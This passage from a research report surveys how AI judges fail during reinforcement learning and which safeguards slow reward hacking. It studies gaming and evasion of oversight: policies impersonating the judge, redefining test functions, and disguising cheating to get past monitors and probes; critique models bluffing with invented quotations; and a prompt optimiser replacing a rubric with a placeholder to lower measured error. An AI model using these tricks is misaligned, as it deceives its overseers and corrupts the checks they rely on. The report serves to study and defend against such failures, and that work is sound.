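Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer gave nearly the same result. A Llama judge's false-positive rate fell similarly, to 3.5%.

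A judge that commits to an answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{solving accuracy}.$$

For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, the limit is 7%. The judge told to recompute reached 71.9%, far above this limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts.

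This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o judged worse after writing its own answer, but that finding concerned questions GPT-4o couldn't solve, whereas Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of its problems. The remedy also gave some judges more tokens for reasoning. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems independently could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on.

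When Zhou used the independent solution as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The remedy stopped the policy from learning to deceive the judge, but accuracy stayed flat in these short runs.

The main result partly carried over to other models and tasks. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two runs, neither changed much. In a test on programming problems, without training or suppressed reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose the one it judged best. Compared with writing a single program, this raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one grew from 20 to 59 points.

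Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points. The method needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't yet work for essays or open-ended advice.

### When one model grades its successor

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI to grade the next. The closest public experiments run only a few rounds from one starting model. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, each model graded the answers that trained its successor. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, again judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% for the first model to 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third. The second gain was slightly smaller than the first, but two rounds of self-grading are too few to show where the gains would end.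 Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off.

Song and colleagues found an earlier limit in mathematics and reasoning. When they repeated the cycle of generating, checking and retraining, the gap in quality between a model's filtered and unfiltered answers fell to zero within a few rounds. Larger models didn't take longer to reach that point. The variety of useful answers also shrank, which leaves less to select from in the next round.

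They also had models check each other's answers. Filtering helped more when the checker was stronger and less when the model writing the answers was stronger, with the other model held fixed in each case. An older model's checks are therefore less useful for training a more capable successor, at least if it checks with the same methods and tools. The new model may then have to do the most demanding judging itself, which brings back the problems of self-grading.

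A loop can also pass on errors through instructions instead of weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge's prompt, keeping the version that agreed best with reference ratings of code quality. At one point the model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped giving ratings and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the average rating than the judge's real scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the placeholder prompt.

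Successive commercial models differ from all these experiments because developers also change the pretraining data, model size and human feedback. New data could correct a mistake that an older judge would have passed on, while text written by the older model could reinforce it. None of these experiments tracks a judge's errors through several separately pretrained generations, so how often either happens is unknown.

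## Which safeguards keep an AI judge's grades reliable during training?

Several safeguards delay or reduce reward hacking. Debate training, for example, kept a policy's accuracy near its peak long after ordinary training against the same judge had started to lower it. But every safeguard has failed in some experiment. Many of the most effective ones also need correct labels or a program that can check answers, and developers usually use AI judges because they have neither.

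### Rewarding a second player for finding mistakes

In debate training, a critique model earns reward when the judge rejects the policy's answer, so the judge reads a case against each answer before deciding. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested this on competition mathematics, calling the policy Alice and the critique model Bob. The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favor Alice, her reward $r$ is 0.75 and Bob's is $1 - r$, or 0.25. One network plays both parts with different prompts and learns from both. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer.

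The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

In the baseline, which had no Bob, the policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

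To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing:

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho)}{a\,(1-a)}}.$$

TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, $\rho$ is the share of answers that are right, and $a$ is the share the judge accepts. The judge in the earlier example, which read 400 right and 600 wrong answers, scores 0.69. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline runs but stayed high for much longer with Bob.

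Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, so training too long did little harm. Without debate, accuracy declined after the peak, and the researchers could find the best checkpoint only because they had the true answers. A developer training a model to write research summaries wouldn't have such answers, so they would see the reward still rising, keep training, and end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests.

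The exact figures are uncertain because they come from three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying settings and a single run on the true answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their analysis treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate also trained more slowly, with a learning rate a quarter as high and only about half of each batch used for Alice's solutions. This slower training could explain some of debate's stability, but on its own wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

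### When the critique model hacks the judge

Bob also learns to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no limit on the length of his objections, he wrote much longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice gets almost no reward whether her solution is right or wrong.

The remedy was to limit Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduce his reward if he wrote more. He could still reason privately at any length. All three limits worked about equally well, but a short objection may not have room to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob still wrote objections in bold type and capitals, demanding a verdict against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They compare his intended role to a defence lawyer's, which is to argue the case whatever the truth, and admit that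 he fell short of it.

Bob's instructions made little difference. Whether the researchers told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice, he often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end. Rewards also overrode Alice's instructions. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she still reached about the same peak accuracy during training.

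In a concurrent study that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that hacking got worse during debate training. Their critique model learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a version with more turns, it agreed with the solution until its last turn, then attacked it when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the policy's accuracy kept rising, probably because their method subtracts each group's average reward, which largely cancels out harshness towards every solution.

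Both studies conclude that a critique model will hack the judge if nothing restrains it. Their outcomes diverged, but the studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their policy could mostly solve before training, and limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. They also reported results from a single random seed.

Debate may help most when the judge is weak. Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Her reply had no benefit with the stronger judge.

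Bob can't easily convey what he knows to the judge. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained him on true labels, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training and found that it improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. Debate helped only when the critique model could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked the objection instead of just summarising it.

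It isn't clear how much the critique model needs to learn during training. In preliminary runs by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, debate with a frozen critique model did no better than having no critique model. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 when it simulated training. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated the effect of each side picking its best out of several. On coding problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed this. Picking the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

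Choosing among samples is a much weaker test than reinforcement learning, which can develop a trick that works on every problem. The simulation's main analysis also covered only 28 problems, partly because generating the samples cost about $500 per problem. A fixed critique may withstand mild optimisation but not a long training run.

Debate also assumes that both players are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they recommend starting debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

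### Objections that a tool can check

Bob's capital letters would be useless if a program decided whether his objection was correct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, built a method on this idea. An answer meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$\text{all criteria met} \iff \min_{c}\, R(x, y, c) = 1,$$

where $R(x,y,c)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise. A critique model tries to find that weakest point, and an outside tool checks it. In a biography, the critique model might pick out a date of birth for the tool to compare with Wikipedia. If the date is wrong, the critique model earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed.

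The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which wrote eight-sentence biographies. The facts are averages per biography.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Tool checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | |
| Fixed reward model, no checks | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check suspected errors | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

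Checking only the suspected errors worked slightly better than checking everything and needed less than a fifth as many checks. But the tool used in training also measured the final result, so the policy may have learned some of the tool's mistakes. The programming evidence is more independent and shows a smaller gain. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the available tests. Wu and colleagues used only 2,000 problems, 9% of the data available to the other method.

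Their experiments also support training the critique model. When they froze it, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, but the share stayed above 39% when the model kept learning. A smaller policy writing biographies reached a slightly higher share of correct facts with a frozen critique model than with one that kept learning (82.5% against 81.7%), but it did so by writing less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

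The method depends on the tool's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training. Wikipedia can settle a birth date, but many tasks raise objections that no program can settle, such as that a eulogy is cold or a research plan is unambitious.

### What to do with flagged rollouts

A developer can also add a monitor, a model that looks for hacking in each rollout, and penalise the rollouts it flags or drop them from training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these options using Qwen3-4B as the policy, with ten runs per setting. In the main experiment, a program earned 3 points for passing its unit tests and 0.5 for compiling. The policy could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. The monitor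 was either an AI judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain the results. Suppose one of eight rollouts cheats and the other seven compile but fail the tests.

| Treatment of the cheating rollout | Its reward | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +2.47 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 2.0 | +2.47 |
| Penalty of 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty of 6 | −2.5 | −2.47 |
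| Drop it | | No update |

A penalty half the size of the reward for passing has no effect in this group, because the cheating rollout still scores highest and dividing by the standard deviation restores its full advantage. In the experiments, light penalties failed to stop the policy from learning to cheat. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more but also increased the incentive to deceive the monitor. In the harshest setting, which used a double-weight penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy producing almost only wrong answers.

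Dropping flagged rollouts, rather than penalising them, gives the policy less information about what triggers the monitor. With a probe, dropping them stopped the policy from shifting its internal activity to avoid detection, though it could still learn kinds of cheating that the probe had always missed. With an AI judge, dropping worked no better than penalising.

When an AI judge monitored rollouts and applied an ordinary penalty for cheating, most runs still ended in cheating. The main problem was that the policy learned to get past the monitor, increasingly by making its cheating look innocent. An explanation followed the code in 29% of cheating rollouts with a monitor, compared with 5% without one. Printed, labelled test cases appeared in 21% with a monitor, compared with 5% without one.

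Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made purely random errors, and these worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, cheating earns an average reward of $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$. By the same calculation, cheating earns more once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82%. A policy can lower a real monitor's accuracy during training by finding its weak spots, but it can't do this when the errors are random.

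Easier training problems also helped, probably because honest attempts then earned more reward. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on an easier set. Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a stricter threshold and a more capable judge in two other tasks. In medical conversations, where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the combination cut the rate of such agreement by 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the reward flaw. In biographies, it cut hacking based on invented facts by 86 points, compared with 9 points for the best probe.

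*Steering RL Training*, an earlier version of the coding experiment with three runs per setting, tested monitors that used the true labels. Penalising every cheating rollout kept cheating close to zero, while dropping those rollouts let it rise to 0.9%. Dropping rollouts can't discourage related behaviour, such as redefining the test function in a program that is also correct. An inaccurate monitor can also drop so many rollouts that the few undetected cheats dominate the update.

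Some cheating starts with the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions to number puzzles written by o4-mini. About 1.2% of the solutions cheated by changing the test or the puzzle. One 7-billion-parameter model that had not cheated before this fine-tuning came to cheat on 96% of puzzles during reinforcement learning. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero and gave the highest rate of honest solutions, about 78%.

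Even small penalties during training also preserved honest performance in that experiment. If a policy already solves many puzzles, its groups include honest solutions that outscore a penalised cheat, unlike the all-failing group in the table. Telling the policy not to modify the tests reduced cheating but badly damaged its performance, and the stricter wording cut honest solutions to zero.

### KL penalties and early stopping

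A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, where the judge was presumably more reliable. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{J(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $J$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Every accepted answer to a prompt gets the same boost, so right and wrong answers keep the proportions they had among the accepted ones. The judge in the earlier example accepted 360 right answers and 120 wrong ones. If these were all answers to one prompt and the penalty were weak, the ideal policy would be right about 75% of the time. On the harder set, with 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones accepted, it would be right only a third of the time.

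The penalty stops the policy from specialising in whichever wrong answers fool the judge, but it also limits any shift towards right answers. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty already reduced hacking, and adding a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only when staying close to the starting model gives better results than further training would.

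Earlier evidence isn't encouraging either. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty achieved no more than stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent hacking of their judges at any strength they tried. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose restricting training differently. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the policy would lose most of the gain. Their method therefore maximises

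$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the average reward and the second term penalises steep slopes. In one run, a judge that could see the correct answers graded a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The slope became much steeper just as the policy began to hack the judge and accuracy collapsed. Penalising the slope prevented this, and the method beat a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory doesn't rule out hacks on flat ground, where a trick works however the policy words the answer.

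*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the words of the prompt, leaving the answer free to change. This is meant to stop the policy from changing how it represents the task. In three tasks, the method kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, without reducing accuracy.

Early stopping works if a developer can tell when to stop. The training loss is a poor signal because it flattens out in both healthy and hacked runs. In *EvalStop* (2026), a study of scheduling many training jobs on shared hardware, a rule based on the loss stopped only 38.3% of hacked runs, along with 24.7% of healthy ones. Stopping every job at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacked.

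That separate evaluation has to measure something the policy hasn't learned to fake. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead used a hacking detector to decide when to stop a Llama 2 run, which gave better results than a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 judged those results, so the comparison again relied on an AI judge.

### Updating the judge and adding others

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. One response is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest rollouts, as Moonshot does with Kimi K2, using tasks that programs can check. The training data then includes new tricks soon after they appear, but they need correct labels. If the old judge supplied the labels, the new one would learn to accept whatever tricks the old one had wrongly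 accepted.

Wong and colleagues let the policy cheat in three unmonitored runs, labelled the results and trained a probe on them. When they repeated the same three runs with the probe, the policy didn't learn to cheat or to evade detection. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the policy's internal activity shifted to evade it about as much as it did with a probe trained on other data. Even a detector built from examples of the actual hack may therefore lose accuracy during a longer run.

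A more capable judge can help. In the coding experiment, replacing Qwen3 235B with GLM 5.1 as the monitor raised the share of problems the trained policy solved from 12.7% to 19.4%. The two monitors had performed about equally well in a test before training, so the test did not show which would stay reliable during training. Reasoning before the verdict helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

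Combining judges helps only if a trick that fools one doesn't fool the rest. Wong and colleagues found that training a policy against Qwen3 235B cut that judge's accuracy by 43%. On the same rollouts, the accuracy of three judges the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. This fits the results from the panels under self-play and from the jury that rejected the same former capitals. Asking one judge eight times, as in the debate experiments, reduces its random variation but not its fixed preferences. Having a judge commit to its own answer before comparing responses prevents some of these shared errors, but only on questions it can solve.

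Changing the format of the judge's task doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton had their judge choose between two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked the judge faster, because the judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness. Requiring solutions to use short, numbered steps should have made them easier to check, but it lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

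### Checks against labels the judge never saw

The safeguards differ in how much correct labelling they require.

| Safeguard | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|
| Debate | None for the rewards |
| Objections checked by a tool | A reliable verdict on every objection checked |
| Penalising or dropping flagged rollouts | Some labelled examples to train the monitor or set its threshold |
| Removing cheating examples | One pass over the data, before reinforcement learning |
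| KL penalty | None for the penalty |
| Early stopping | Repeated labelled tests, or a substitute for them |
| Updating the judge | New labels for the policy's latest rollouts |
| Adding judges | None for the verdicts |

Even safeguards that need no labels have settings that someone must choose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had the correct answers, so they could see that unlimited objections ruined accuracy and that a limit of 150 words didn't. Someone using debate to train a model to give career advice would have no such answers to check against. They would have to guess the limit or reuse the one from mathematics, which may not be the best one for career advice.

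Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the need for labels if the same judge grades the answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller with an AI judge than with the true answers. This is probably because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. Validation reward can therefore be high even in a run with severe reward hacking.

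An audit compares some of the judge's verdicts with labels from people or a program and keeps those labels out of training. It has to use the policy's current rollouts, because a judge can stay accurate on old answers while the policy learns to produce new ones that the judge grades too highly. Suppose a person checks 200 accepted rollouts and finds that 50 are wrong. The error rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 31%. An audit of this size would detect a rise to 50% later in training but could easily miss a rise to 28%. Checking some rejected rollouts as well would show whether the judge is turning down right answers on a particular subject.

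For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but it failed badly for Liu and colleagues, who found by reading the answers that their strongest judge had given top marks to refusals that cited invented rules.

People can read a sample of the rollouts, though not all of them. Checking 200 rollouts every 50 steps of a 1,000-step run takes 4,000 labels, which would cost roughly $4,000 to $40,000 at the prices Lambert gives for human preference labels. It would cost far more if each check required an expert to follow hours of an agent's work. On tasks where experts disagree, a larger sample wouldn't settle which verdicts are right.
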